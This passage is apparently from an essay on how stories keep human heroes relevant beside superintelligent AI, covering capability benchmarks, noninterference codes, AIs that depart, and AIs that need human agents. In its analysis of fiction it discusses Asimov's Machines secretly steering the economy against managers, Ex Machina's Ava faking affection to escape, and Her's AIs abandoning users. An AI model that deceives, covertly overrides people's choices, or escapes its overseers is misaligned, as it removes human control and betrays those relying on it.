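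METR's newer tests give similar results. Its staff asked models to design evaluations and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The usual explanation is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a computer can check the answer and hard when the task is to choose a good research question. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is large and growing. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, Naam finds that the lengths projected from METR's trend are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's.

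A writer could therefore plausibly claim that a machine might translate six million languages and still need Luke at the guns. But the evidence doesn't support a fixed limit on what machines can do. Epoch had to remove one chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty. Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. METR rates recent ones as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier they were clearly below it, though METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends in such hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

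An AI's abilities can also be uneven without having a ceiling. It can be much better at mathematics than at graphic design and still be better than every human at both. Even its weakest ability could eventually surpass that of the best human, leaving the hero with no advantage. A writer can reasonably assume that some human advantages will survive the next ten years, but a story set in the twenty-fourth century needs a reason why those particular gaps never closed.

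Fictional machines also tend to have different weaknesses from real ones. Data struggles with jokes and can't use contractions, and C-3PO recites odds while Han Solo flies by instinct. These machines are accurate about facts but clumsy with language and feeling, and they usually err by being too cautious, as when CASE calls the docking impossible. Today's models are fluent and often funny, and they tend not to be cautious enough. In Hong's tests, they relied on first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. When Mollick asked Fable to recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first version was accurate but joyless. The model fixed each fault Mollick pointed out within minutes, but it hadn't found any of them itself.

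Pulaski comes closest to describing the AI of 2026. She complains that Data can only recombine what he has read, and the computer does the same when it builds its second mystery from old Holmes plots. Hong found that models given research tasks also reused existing ideas. The writers dropped this limit a few minutes later because the episode needed Moriarty, but keeping it would have given the crew the believable job of supplying ideas the computer lacked.

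## Powerful AIs that choose not to interfere

A superintelligence with unlimited abilities still leaves room for a human hero if it won't use them. The third premise of the redundancy argument is that the superintelligence is willing to act. In some stories it isn't, because it follows a *noninterference code*, a rule or principle against intervening in the affairs of weaker beings.

Life under a powerful AI that chooses not to interfere can look much the same as life under two other kinds of AI. One steers events in secret, so that people only think they are in charge. The other holds back because people require it to. Microsoft, for example, wants its models never to resist correction or shutdown, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The three respond differently to a request for help. An AI with a noninterference code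 refuses, one that works in secret has probably started helping already, and one under human control helps once the right person gives the order.

### Codes of noninterference in fiction

The most famous code of this kind binds humans. *Star Trek*'s Prime Directive applies to every crew in Starfleet, the service that operates the *Enterprise*. It is strictest about planets without faster-than-light travel, whose people aren't even supposed to learn that the visitors exist. (The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" have a Prime Directive too, but theirs commands them to look after people.)

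To a planet of farmers, Captain Picard's crew in Star Trek are close to a superintelligence. They could quickly cure the farmers' diseases and end their wars, but the Prime Directive requires them to leave without making contact. The crew are still the heroes, because the episode is about whether they should help. In a story about an AI that won't interfere, the human characters are in the farmers' position instead.

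In the *Star Trek* episode "Errand of Mercy" (1967), Captain James Kirk of the *Enterprise* urges the villagers of Organia to resist an invasion by the Klingon Empire and can't understand why they won't. They turn out to be beings of pure energy, far more advanced than humans or Klingons, who find interference distasteful. When the two fleets are about to fight, the Organians make every weapon too hot to hold. Kirk protests that they have no right to interfere, until one of them asks whether he is defending a right to kill millions of people.

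In Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003), a superintelligence called the Eschaton objects to only one kind of human behaviour. A review on Fourmilab gives its one commandment: "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone. Or else." The Eschaton comes into being on Earth in the twenty-first century and removes nine-tenths of the population, whom Blaschke describes it scattering across thousands of light years and thousands of years into the past. Travellers later find their descendants on habitable planets, each with a monument on which the Eschaton explains that it is not their god.

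The Eschaton forbids anyone to use time travel in a way that could change its own past. Relativity implies that a faster-than-light ship could, by the right route, get home before it left, and someone could use such a ship to stop the Eschaton from ever existing. Its punishments range from hurling an object at a planet at close to the speed of light to blowing up a star. The reviewer says it feels no more remorse about them than a baker feels about yeast. People who obey the rule can otherwise do as they like.

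The rule also gives the human characters a job. The New Republic, an empire that keeps most of its subjects at a Victorian level of technology, sends a war fleet to recover a colony by a route that comes very close to time travel. Rachel Mansour, a United Nations arms inspector, goes along to keep the fleet from provoking the Eschaton, because Earth supplied some of the technology and could share the punishment. In Lebkowsky's *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (2003), an online discussion of the novel, Stross called the Eschaton "a tap-dance around the yawning abyss of the Vingean singularity". It also let him include faster-than-light travel without letting effects come before their causes.

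The Sophotechs of John C. Wright's *The Golden Age* (2002) are kind, superintelligent AIs in a rich, nearly immortal society that fills the solar system. They give advice freely but won't use force on a person for his own good, because they believe people own their lives and have the right to ruin them. The hero, Phaethon, discovers that he once agreed to have part of his memory locked away. His household's Sophotech knows what is missing but honors the agreement by not telling him. He is free to unlock the memories, but if he does, everyone, including the AIs, will boycott him. His wife has withdrawn into a permanent dream, and the Sophotech that looks after her won't wake her because she asked not to be woken.

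The Culture usually interferes in less developed civilisations, but in Banks's novella "The State of the Art" (1989) its Contact section decides to leave Earth alone. The Contact ship *Arbitrary* visits in secret in 1977. Diziet Sma, one of the human crew, wants the Culture to step in, while her colleague Linter loves Earth as it is and decides to stay for good. The ship listens to both of them. Banks told Conyers that Earth was, for the moment, part of a control group in an experiment on whether deliberate interference does any good.

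The four Machines in Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) interfere in secret while appearing only to advise the planners of the world economy. People remain free to ignore their advice. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, notices small errors that the Machines shouldn't make, such as a steel company producing 20,000 tons too much and a canal in Mexico running two months late. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot minds, works out that the Machines aren't malfunctioning. Some managers belong to a movement against the Machines and have been disregarding their advice. The Machines allow for this and make each of these managers lose just enough to drop out of an influential job. They keep this secret because knowing about it would hurt people's pride.

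Byerley complains that humanity has lost its say in its own future, and Calvin replies that it never really had one. The Machines do interfere, but covertly. Whatever a manager decides, they guide the economy to where they want it.

### How help can cost more than it gives

A kind machine could have a good reason to hold back, because people value choosing for themselves. Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) describes two ways help from a much stronger agent can do harm. The help may be so powerful that the result no longer depends on what the person does. Or people may think it so reliable that they stop trying, as some heirs do with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund. A superintelligence might be able to predict and arrange a person's whole future, which even parents who spoil their child can't do.

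In his main example, an AI wants a businesswoman to end up with at least $1,000,000. It forecasts that she will earn $999,750 by herself, so it gives her $250. By one measure, she made 99.975% of the money and the AI hardly interfered. But if she were going to stay in bed all year, the AI would foresee that and give her the whole million. She ends up with $1,000,000 either way, so her work makes no difference to the total. Now suppose the AI gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does. She ends up with $1,999,750 if she works and $1,000,000 if she doesn't. The AI interferes less with the larger gift, because every dollar she earns adds to her total.

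This is a numerical version of the redundancy argument. The AI that gives her $250 makes her redundant while doing almost nothing visible. So a superintelligence that rarely acts doesn't necessarily leave people in charge. If it would step in whenever things departed from its plan, it decides the outcome even in years when it does nothing.

The amount the AI guarantees matters a lot, though. If it promised only to bring her up to $20,000, she would finish with $999,750 if she worked and $20,000 if she didn't. She would be safe from destitution, but anything above $20,000 would depend on her own work.

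Yudkowsky imagines a sceptic who finds it peculiar that the businesswoman apparently cares about the reasoning behind the gift as well as the gift itself, which makes her hard to help. Yudkowsky grants that often only the result matters. If he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI found the cure. But people also care about how their own lives go, and a helper with their interests at heart has to respect that. A commenter on the essay put it more simply, saying that what matters is what the AI would have done if the businesswoman had worked more or less hard.

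Hiding the help doesn't solve the problem. An AI could announce that it will never rescue anyone and then secretly rescue people anyway, and a superintelligence might keep up the pretence. But people want to steer their lives, not just believe that they do. On this view, Asimov's Machines wrong the people they enrich. Calvin has a point that economic forces nobody understood had always pushed people about, but the Machines, unlike those forces, watch each person's decision and arrange to cancel it.

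Yudkowsky himself proposes improving the rules of the world and then leaving people alone. He compares such rules to gravity. Because gravity makes no exceptions, engineers learn how it works and design aeroplanes accordingly instead of praying for it to spare them. Courts that follow precedent offer a similar benefit, since people can plan around a predictable law even when it isn't the best possible one. The Eschaton's commandment is brutal, but it is a rule of this type because it is short and public, and no one can persuade the Eschaton to make an exception.

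One reader objected that the improvements people would most want are complicated. Nobody could write "No child dies of an illness" as a one-line law of physics, and a mind would have to decide how to apply it in each case. Someone replied that people can predict judges, whose reasoning is also complicated, by reasoning the same way themselves, but conceded that this works less well when the judge is far cleverer than everyone in court.

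### The problem of evil

Theologians have debated a similar kind of restraint for centuries. An all-powerful and perfectly good God would presumably prevent suffering, yet people suffer. A common reply is that God allows evil for the sake of free will. In *God, Freedom, and Evil* (1974), the philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that a world with free people may be worth more than one without them, and that even God can't make a person freely do right every time. A novelist can use almost the same reply to explain why a benevolent superintelligence doesn't stop a war.

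The free will defence has well-known weaknesses, and they get worse when an AI takes God's place. Earthquakes and cancers don't result from anyone's choice, so preventing them wouldn't override free will. Some theologians answer that such dangers give people the chance to be brave or generous. But that chance does little for a four-year-old with leukaemia, and the child's doctors would rather have a cure than a chance to be brave.

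A murderer uses his freedom once and takes away all of his victim's, so someone who values choice for its own sake should want the AI to stop him. The AI could do this without interfering with his mind. The philosopher Steven Boër pointed out in 1978 that God could let people make wicked decisions but still prevent the harm. The Organians do this when both commanders are ready to fight and find that their weapons don't work.

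Defenders of free will can answer that decisions stop being serious if nothing bad ever comes of them. A man who knows that no knife will cut anyone isn't really choosing whether to be a killer. This is a fair objection to preventing every harm, but a weaker one to preventing only the worst harms. People in a world without murder would still have plenty to be responsible for, since they could break promises, neglect their children and waste their talents.

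In *Fun Theory*, the series that includes his essay on help, Yudkowsky presents his ideas about what makes a future worth living in as part of a reply to theodicy, the attempt to justify God's permitting evil. If freedom and self-reliance are valuable, a world designed to provide them would contain hard problems that people could solve by their own efforts, but it is hard to see why it would also contain malaria.

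An AI has one excuse that God lacks, because it didn't make the world and so isn't to blame for malaria. But a passer-by who didn't push a child into a pond still ought to pull the child out, at least if it's easy, and many rescues would be easy for a superintelligence. A believer may also hope that God makes up for suffering in an afterlife, but a machine that lets people die could make it up to them only by building an afterlife itself.

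### Kind refusals and convenient ones

These arguments suggest that an AI's restraint in a story may well be kind if the people who come to harm chose the risk and wouldn't want anyone to rescue them. Otherwise, it is hard to call it kind. It also matters whether the author has the AI break its rule against interfering exactly when the plot needs it to.

Phaethon knows the penalty for recovering his memories before he does it, and his wife chose her dream. Her case is still uncomfortable, because she can't change her mind in a permanent dream, and a good friend might at least want to wake her once and ask. Linter, in Banks's novella, also makes his own choice. He has the ship remove the bodily enhancements that Culture people have so that he can live as one of us, and he dies in an attack on a New York street.

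Nobody else on Earth got a choice. In 1977, the Khmer Rouge were killing or starving well over a million Cambodians, who didn't know that a Culture ship overhead could have stopped it. Banks's phrase "control group" makes this look worse. Doctors may withhold a treatment from some patients in a trial while they don't know whether it works, and the patients have to agree to take part. But the Culture has been interfering for most of nine thousand years, and Banks told Conyers that it would answer any doubter with a mass of statistics showing that it does good. The Culture could reply that the statistics depend on having planets to compare, and that some effects take centuries to appear. That might justify leaving a few planets alone for a while, but not watching a genocide on one of them.

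The Prime Directive is worse still, because it largely prevents people from asking for help. In "Pen Pals" (1989), Data makes radio contact with a girl on a planet that is breaking apart. Picard is ready to let her people die until he hears her frightened voice and decides that it is a plea he can answer. The crew stabilize the planet, and the doctor removes the girl's memory of Data. In "Homeward" (1994), the people of another dying planet would surely have asked for help too, but they have no radio and don't know there is anyone to ask. Picard and his officers watch the planet's atmosphere disappear, and one village survives only because a human observer has smuggled its people aboard against orders.

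The *Star Trek* episode "Dear Doctor" (2002) takes place before Starfleet has its directive against interference. A species dying of a genetic disease begs the crew of an early *Enterprise* for a cure. The ship's doctor finds one, but the captain withholds it, partly because a second species on the planet might flourish if the first died out. He presents this as a refusal to play God, though withholding a cure for that reason seems very close to playing God.

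The writers' exceptions follow no clear principle. In "The Return of the Archons" (1967), the episode that introduced the directive, Kirk breaks it by talking an ancient computer that runs a peaceful but stifled society into destroying itself. He argues that the directive protects only living, growing cultures. The Organians are also inconsistent. They stop one war with the Klingons because they can't bear violence, but stay away when the two powers again come close to war in the films. Stross is more disciplined. His characters know from the start what the Eschaton forbids, and it makes no exceptions when a likeable person is in danger. Because the Eschaton isn't benevolent, Stross doesn't have to justify its indifference.

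In "Symbiosis" (1988), Picard defends the Prime Directive better, saying that interference with less developed civilisations has always ended in disaster, however good the intentions. Human history partly supports him, and so does *Singularity Sky*. The New Republic loses its colony because the Festival, a travelling swarm of machines, drops telephones from the sky and grants wishes in return for stories. Everybody gets what they ask for, and the society collapses within days. A lifelong revolutionary sees his ideal economy arrive and vanish before he can adjust to it. Consent evidently isn't enough when a million people agree at once to things that will change one another's lives.

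But Picard's defence rests on ignorance, and a superintelligence would know much more than Picard. It could foresee more of the side effects and slow down when it saw trouble coming. As a helper gets cleverer, it is less likely to blunder but more likely to leave people nothing to decide, which is the danger Yudkowsky describes. As it improved, an aligned AI would therefore have less reason to avoid treating a disease but more reason to avoid planning somebody's career.

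Such an AI might act like the one that guaranteed the businesswoman $20,000. It would prevent disasters that almost nobody would choose, such as plagues and massacres, and tell people plainly which ones it would prevent. Beyond that, it would advise those who asked and let adults climb dangerous mountains, found doomed companies and vote unwisely. It might introduce big changes slowly, and keep away from a community that wanted to manage alone, as long as the children could leave when they grew up. Some cases would be hard, such as that of Phaethon's wife. If the AI were unsure what people wanted, it could ask them, which Starfleet's crews mostly can't do.

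Thriller writers may have a powerful AI let a city burn out of respect for its inhabitants, but this is a plot convenience, because thrillers need disasters. We could expect an aligned AI to let people make their own choices in love, work and politics, but not to leave a bomb for the hero to defuse. In *Mission: Impossible III*, it would disable the explosive capsule in the young agent's head and let Ethan Hunt make his own mistakes as a husband.

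## Endings in which the AI leaves

In a *departure ending*, before the story is over, the superintelligence leaves humanity, falls silent or passes to another plane of existence, and people have to manage without it. This removes the redundancy argument's fourth premise, that the superintelligence is still there. A writer can therefore make the machine all-powerful and benevolent, let it act freely, and still keep a human hero. An AI that stays but refuses to interfere might relent if things got bad enough, but nobody can appeal to one that has gone.

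### Samantha and Theodore

Theodore Twombly, the hero of Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), writes other people's personal letters for a living and is putting off signing his divorce papers. He buys a new operating system, which its makers advertise as a consciousness, and chooses a female voice for it. When he asks its name, it says Samantha. In Jonze's screenplay, she explains that she has just read a book of 180,000 baby names in two hundredths of a second and liked that one best.

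In *Her*, Samantha starts as Theodore's secretary. She goes through several thousand of his old emails, keeps the 86 funny ones, corrects his spelling and reminds him about meetings. She soon starts reading advice columns because she wants to be as complicated as the people in them. She and Theodore fall in love. She writes music for him and, without asking him, sends a selection of his letters to a publisher, who accepts it. Theodore owes his one professional triumph in the film largely to her, though he did write the letters.

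At first Samantha worries about having no body. By the time of a picnic with another couple, she is glad of it, because she can be everywhere at once and isn't stuck in a body that will die. The humans laugh awkwardly. On holiday in a snowbound cabin, she introduces Theodore to a version of Alan Watts, a philosopher who died in the 1970s, that a group of OSes has built from his writings. She and Watts have been holding a few dozen conversations at once about feelings that have no names. She asks Theodore if he minds her and Watts continuing "post-verbally", and he goes for a walk.

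In *Her*, Samantha, the operating system Theodore loves, one day doesn't answer him. He runs out of his office and has reached the subway steps when she calls. She had shut down to install an upgrade that she and other OSes wrote so they could think without matter. Watching the people going past, he asks whether she is talking to anyone else. She says she is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641. She tells him that a heart isn't a box that fills up, and that loving the others makes her love him more. When he says she is either his or not his, she answers that she is both.

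Near the end of *Her*, Samantha asks Theodore to lie down with her and tells him that all the OSes are leaving. She compares her life with him to a book she loves but now reads so slowly that the spaces between the words are almost infinite, and she says she lives in those spaces. She can't explain where she is going, but she tells him to come and find her if he ever gets there. After she has gone, Theodore dictates a letter to his ex-wife, Catherine, apologising for everything he needed her to be. It is the first letter we see him finish in his own name. He then fetches his neighbour Amy, whose OS friend has also left, and they sit on the roof of their building and watch the sun come up.

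Spike Jonze insisted that *Her* was not a film about technology. Grantland's *Spike Jonze Would Like You to Know 'Her' Is NOT About Technology* reports that when a BBC interviewer described it as being about falling in love with your software, he replied, "That's the setting." He told NPR (2013) that his subject was people's yearning to connect and whatever inside them prevents it, which he thought was probably as old as people are. The film's soft, sunny Los Angeles also serves that subject. Jonze told Monks Kaufman (2014), in *Spike Jonze*, that loneliness hurts more in a world where everything feels as if you ought to be happy.

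On his account, the ending is a break-up, and Samantha is the partner who outgrows the other. In *The Ascent of the Machine* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher George Dunn finds a much older model for her growth in Plato's *Symposium*, where love is a ladder. The lover begins with one beautiful person, comes to see the beauty of many, and ends by contemplating beauty itself, with nothing physical mixed in. Samantha goes from Theodore to the 641 and then to something beyond matter, so the machine takes the place of Plato's human lover, and Theodore becomes a rung on the ladder. Dunn believes that Samantha's love is real, unlike the affection that the robot Ava fakes in *Ex Machina* (2014) to escape her maker's house. Even so, he writes that Samantha leaves Theodore once he has outlived his usefulness, just as Ava leaves the man who frees her.

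Plato's ladder of love fits the order of events in *Her* very well, but it doesn't explain why Samantha has to leave. Plato's lover has limited time and attention, so any hour he gives to beauty itself is an hour away from the person he first loved. Samantha has already fallen in love with 641 others without giving Theodore any less of her time. In the *Republic*, Plato describes another climber, a prisoner who escapes from a cave of shadows into the sunlight and must go back down to help the people still inside.

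### Robin Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson enjoyed *Her* but was tired of hearing people call it a realistic portrayal of AI. In *Her Isn't Realistic*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias from the film's Oscar season, he asks readers to imagine a version of *Titanic* in which the iceberg makes a big hole in the ship but the ship never sinks. The passengers just take a different route around the hole and enjoy the fresh air.

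In *Her*, Theodore pays a small amount for an AI far more powerful than most human minds and uses it mainly to chat. He doesn't have it do his job, his friends don't lose their jobs to it, and they all keep earning good money. A few months later, the AIs free themselves from matter and leave together for a place they can't describe, and they "refuse to leave copies to stay with humans". Hanson compares the plot to a story in which drugstores sell nuclear weapons to children for a dollar each. That story ends after a few children use theirs to dig a fun cave and somebody mislays all the rest.

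Hanson grants that the film may be right about how one man would respond to one such AI, but he objects to how it portrays the rest of the world. He thinks Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001) does better, because its robots are worth a lot of money, take people's jobs, improve gradually, and look human but have alien minds.

Jonze could reply that he never meant to forecast the future. He told FilmLinc Daily, in *Spike Jonze on "Her" Femininity and His Vision of the Future* (2013), that he and his team cared less about what things will look like than about the future they wanted. That is why their Los Angeles has a superb subway. This is a fair defence of the film, but Hanson was arguing with its admirers. His objection is also a problem for the ending in particular.

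Theodore's job writing letters in *Her* should be among the first that AI replaces. Samantha improves a few phrases in his letters on about her second day, apologising for not being much of a poet, and her abilities grow quickly after that. His employer could replace the whole office with her. If it did, and hospitals, airlines and power companies did the same with their own staff, the OSes would be checking prescriptions and balancing the electricity grid by the time they left. Theodore and Amy would then be sitting above a blacked-out city in which people were dying. The goodbye is gentle only because people depend on the AIs for nothing but company, so the ending requires an economy in which AIs haven't replaced workers, which Hanson finds unbelievable.

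Jonze also keeps the older software running. When Theodore dictates his letter to Catherine, the plain synthetic voice that asked him the setup questions for Samantha takes it down. The AI's departure returns him to roughly the technology he had at the start.

### Other machines that go quiet

In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981), the Pentagon builds a series of increasingly intelligent computers to help it fight wars, and the two best lose interest in the work. One, Honest Annie, stops talking to people. The other, Golem XIV, takes up philosophy and lectures to human audiences on how badly evolution designed them. He holds back his development for a time so they can still follow him. Then he falls silent too, which a review on Lem.pl calls an "inexplicable departure from the human world".

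Golem never claims to be fond of anyone. Lem said that Golem shares only one trait with people, a cool and unstoppable curiosity. In *Lem's opinion*, Lem says he concluded while writing the lectures that a brain could exist without a personality, so Golem regards taking on a character as a constraint on his mind. Golem also thinks human emotions are superfluous, a view Lem did not share. Such a mind needs no excuse for leaving, because nothing in it would make it stay for its audience's sake.

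The AI at the end of William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) is almost as detached. With the help of a hacker named Case, two AIs merge into a mind that spans the world's entire computer network. When Case asks how things will be different, it tells him they won't be. It has found another of its kind to talk to, around Alpha Centauri, and Case goes back to work. In the sequels, the mind has broken into fragments, some of which present themselves as voodoo gods and make bargains with people. The fragments let Gibson bring AIs back into human affairs after the first book's ending had removed them.

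In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), Mike probably has no choice about leaving. He is the computer that runs the telephones, the air and much else for a colony on the Moon. He has become conscious, loves jokes, and helps a few human friends win independence from Earth. After Earth bombs the colony, the computer still does its routine work, but Mike no longer speaks. His friend Mannie, a computer technician, keeps trying to reach him and never learns whether the bombs cut off too many of his parts or something else went wrong. The new government soon passes the kind of petty rules Mannie had hoped to be rid of. Mike's silence looks like an injury, so we can't judge from it how much he cared, and a reader today is more likely to ask why he had no backup.

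The robots in Becky Chambers's *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021) negotiate their departure. They worked in factories on a moon called Panga until they became conscious. People then offered them citizenship, but they politely declined because they had known only things that humans designed and wanted to see the wilderness. The people promised not to follow. Centuries later, a robot named Mosscap walks out of the forest to ask how everyone is doing and what they need. These robots aren't superintelligent, so they never threatened to make anyone redundant. But Chambers shows how people manage after the AI leaves, which *Her* does not. Without the robots, the people of Panga lost their industrial economy and had to build a different one, which is much more pleasant by Mosscap's time.

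In Banks's Culture novels, sufficiently advanced civilisations and individual Minds can *Sublime*, or pass out of the material universe. In a 2010 interview published by Roberts (2014), Banks described this as a move into a state of pure energy, in the tightly folded dimensions that string theorists talk about, and said that it was "definitely not any sort of religious nonsense". Those who go rarely take much further interest in those who stay. Subliming is useful to Banks because his galaxy is billions of years old, and civilisations far older than the Culture could have made its people and Minds as superfluous as Theodore in *Her* if most of them had not left.

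### Leaving a part behind

Samantha is holding 8,317 conversations, including Theodore's, when he finds out about them, so his is about 0.012% of the total. In his review of the film, *Our personal AI companions of the future*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil sees a problem with the ending, because each human relationship takes up a smaller share of the OSes' capacity as they grow. By the end, Samantha could keep Theodore company with a trivial portion of her capacity, and he still needs an assistant and a therapist. Kurzweil thinks she develops too fast, since he expects human-level AI to double in capability about once a year. Even at that rate, Theodore's share would shrink about a thousandfold in ten years.

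The widening spaces between the words, which Samantha gives as her reason for leaving, don't help explain why she leaves. A person reading one name a second would take 50 hours to read her book of baby names, so she was reading about nine million times faster than a person on the evening she met Theodore. At that speed, the gap of less than half a second between one of his words and the next would already have felt like six weeks. Yet she evidently found something to do during those gaps, and she enjoyed his company.

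Samantha has better reasons to leave completely. She tells Theodore on their first evening that her ability to grow is what makes her who she is. By this standard, a part of her that stayed at his level would be somebody else, and a part that kept growing would presumably want to follow the rest. If that part were conscious, making it stay against its will would be cruel. This is a strong argument against leaving Theodore a lover, but not against leaving him a program that sorts his email, or leaving everyone a medical textbook a century ahead of their own. Samantha also can't easily claim that her new home is out of range, because she keeps talking to Theodore for some time after the upgrade that takes her beyond matter.

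So when an AI with these abilities leaves nothing behind, a reader can reasonably suspect that it doesn't care much. A critic in Grantland's *A 'Flowers for Algernon' for the Digital Age* concludes that the smarter our tools become, the less they will need us. That is probably true, but parents don't need their babies either, and most stay. Golem leaves because he has no such attachment to humans. If Samantha leaves for the same reason, either she never loved in the way she said she did, or her love has worn off.

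Love can fade, but an AI that cared about Theodore would have had a reason to be careful with any upgrade that might make it stop caring. A father might turn down a job for the same reason if he expected it to make him a stranger to his children. An AI whose goodwill fades as it becomes more powerful was only temporarily aligned, and it could do worse things to people than leave them.

Samantha and Chambers's robots both have a claim to lives of their own. Theodore bought her, and the robots worked in factories for people who never thought to pay them. Such a claim is a good reason to refuse a burden, but it weakens as the burden shrinks. Each robot has a single body and can't watch a river while working on an assembly line, so nobody would call the robots heartless for walking into the forest. Samantha would give up about as much for Theodore as he gives up to water a houseplant, so it is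 less unfair to expect her to stay.

A kinder possibility is that the OSes leave because people will be better off without them. The film's last minutes partly support this. Theodore apologises to a woman he hurt and takes the hand of a friend who has been in his building all along. Yudkowsky's worry that people will stop trying if help is too reliable also applies to love, because a man with a perfectly attentive companion in his ear may never learn to put up with anyone else.

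Samantha doesn't give this as her reason, though. In the farewell scene she talks only about where she is now and who she has become. It would also be a strange policy to apply to everyone on the same day. The customers must include people who can't leave the house and people who rely on their OS to get through the night. A therapist who thinks her patients have become too dependent on her warns them, spaces out the appointments and gives them a number to call. The robots of Panga come close to this standard, since they talk the matter over before they go and eventually send someone to check on the humans.

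An AI that leaves for people's own good could be wrong about what is good for them. To find out, it would have to keep watching and be ready to return if they were suffering. It would then be following a noninterference code rather than leaving, and like the Organians, it would have to decide which disasters to allow.

The most likely explanation for Samantha's departure in *Her* is that Jonze needed it for the ending. Kurzweil found that ending satisfying because Theodore could now pursue a "real girl". Another critic objects in *Samantha Leaves* that her disappearance reassures an audience that wants humans to stay in control. The Washington Free Beacon's *'Her' Review* jokes that in Jonze's future AI will just leave us, "like everyone else we've ever loved", which is close to what Jonze said he was doing. A person who ends a relationship has to leave entirely, but Samantha could have left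 part of herself behind. A few scenes earlier, she tells Theodore that she is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641. If part of her had stayed, Theodore would have taken it up to the roof in his earpiece, and Amy would have stayed downstairs talking to her own AI.

Banks's Culture could also have left long ago, by Subliming, but he has it stay. He told Roberts that the Culture has put off Subliming, at least for now, because it wants to improve the universe it already lives in, and that to Sublime is "ultimately" selfish. The Culture's Minds are like Plato's escaped prisoner, except that nobody has to order them back into the cave. They look after their human passengers while thinking about things far more interesting than them.

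In *Look to Windward* (2000), Banks suggests that the Minds stay because their original designers passed on some of their own concerns. Civilisations in his galaxy sometimes try to build a perfect AI, free of its makers' biases and attachments, and it always Sublimes at once, leaving the material universe. If Banks is right, an AI won't become attached to people just by becoming more intelligent. Its makers have to build in that attachment, which it may then keep as its intelligence grows.

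In the same novel, part of an alien species, the Chelgrians, has Sublimed but kept in touch, and it maintains a real heaven for the species' dead. Billions of Chelgrians have died in a civil war that the Culture helped to cause, and their priests say the war dead can't enter heaven until someone has killed as many of the Culture's people. Staying in contact doesn't guarantee that the Sublimed will be kind, but it is evidently possible, so in Banks's universe most of those who fall silent have chosen to.

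An aligned AI might well find something better to do than answer email, but we could expect it to do both for as long as anyone wanted its help. If people asked it to leave, it would give them time to prepare and a way to call it back. Neither course would have led to the ending of *Her*, in which Theodore goes up to the roof at dawn with only Amy to talk to.

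## Reasons stories give for an AI to need human agents

The redundancy argument's fifth premise is that the superintelligence can act without human help, but writers have found several reasons why a benevolent AI that stays and wants to help might still send a person. Some AIs miss things that people notice. Others have no body, or can reach the world only through a narrow channel. An AI may want an agent it can disown, or have to deal with people who will accept only a human. It may also be able to do the job itself but send a person so that the person can feel useful.

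An AI can need human agents without leaving them much to decide. A general needs soldiers, but if one refuses to march, another takes his place and the plan stays the same. A human agent's choices therefore matter only if the AI would have trouble replacing the agent and the agent could really have chosen otherwise.

### People who see what the machines miss

The main character of Banks's *Consider Phlebas* (1987) fights against the Culture, but a few chapters show the war from the Culture's side. These chapters introduce Fal 'Ngeestra, a Referer. Reactor's *The Culture Reread* (2018) explains that only thirty or forty of the Culture's eighteen trillion citizens can forecast events as well as a well-informed Mind. The Minds consult Fal like an oracle and watch her constantly except when she goes climbing.

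Fal is recovering from a climbing accident when a drone called Jase brings her a problem. A Mind has escaped from the enemy by hiding on a dead planet, which belongs to beings so powerful that even the Culture is afraid to annoy them. If the enemy captures the Mind, the war could last three to seven months longer. Fal therefore rules out attacking the planet and asks for time to think. Any competent staff officer could have done the same. To show her doing better, Banks would have had to think of something that a Mind would miss, which is the difficulty Vinge's Law describes.

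Banks was never comfortable with the idea of Referers. When a reader asked why they had vanished from the later books, he replied in SFX's *Interview Iain M Banks, Part Two* that they were one of his "weaker inventions" in *Phlebas*. He said it was "silly" to think that AIs couldn't do this work themselves after thousands of years of artificial intelligence. He had at least mentioned in the novel that the Culture was studying how Referers did it, and by the later books the Minds had learned to do it too.

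Banks could have given the Minds a stronger reason to consult Fal. When two equally good forecasters make unrelated mistakes, averaging their estimates cuts the typical error by about 30%. Fal could therefore be worth consulting even if she were no better than a Mind, as long as she made different mistakes. But the Minds could get the same benefit from a new Mind with an unusual design, without searching half a trillion people for someone like Fal.

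### Trade between humans and Minds

AIs might still employ people even if the AIs are better at everything. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny*, an essay about the Culture, makes this argument and credits it to Adam Smith, though economists usually credit David Ricardo. A country that is worse than its neighbour at making every product can still profit from trading with it by making whatever it is least bad at, which economists call its *comparative advantage*.

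Another commenter illustrated the idea with numbers. Suppose that in a year a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, and a human can make one widget or one gadget. The Mind gives up two gadgets for every widget it makes, while the human gives up only one. Suppose also that everybody wants one widget and as many gadgets as possible. Working alone, the Mind makes the widget and 1,998 gadgets. If the human makes the widget, the Mind has time to make 2,000 gadgets. The human's work therefore adds two gadgets, and the human can trade the widget for nearly two gadgets before the Mind would rather make its own.

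This works because the Mind's time is the only thing in short supply. The commenter then supposed that resources are scarce instead, and that one unit of them will support either a human or a Mind. A human and a Mind can make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets, while two Minds can make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. The human's work is worth two gadgets, but the same resources would yield 2,000 if they supported another Mind. On output alone, the human is worth supporting only if he uses less than a thousandth of the resources a Mind uses.

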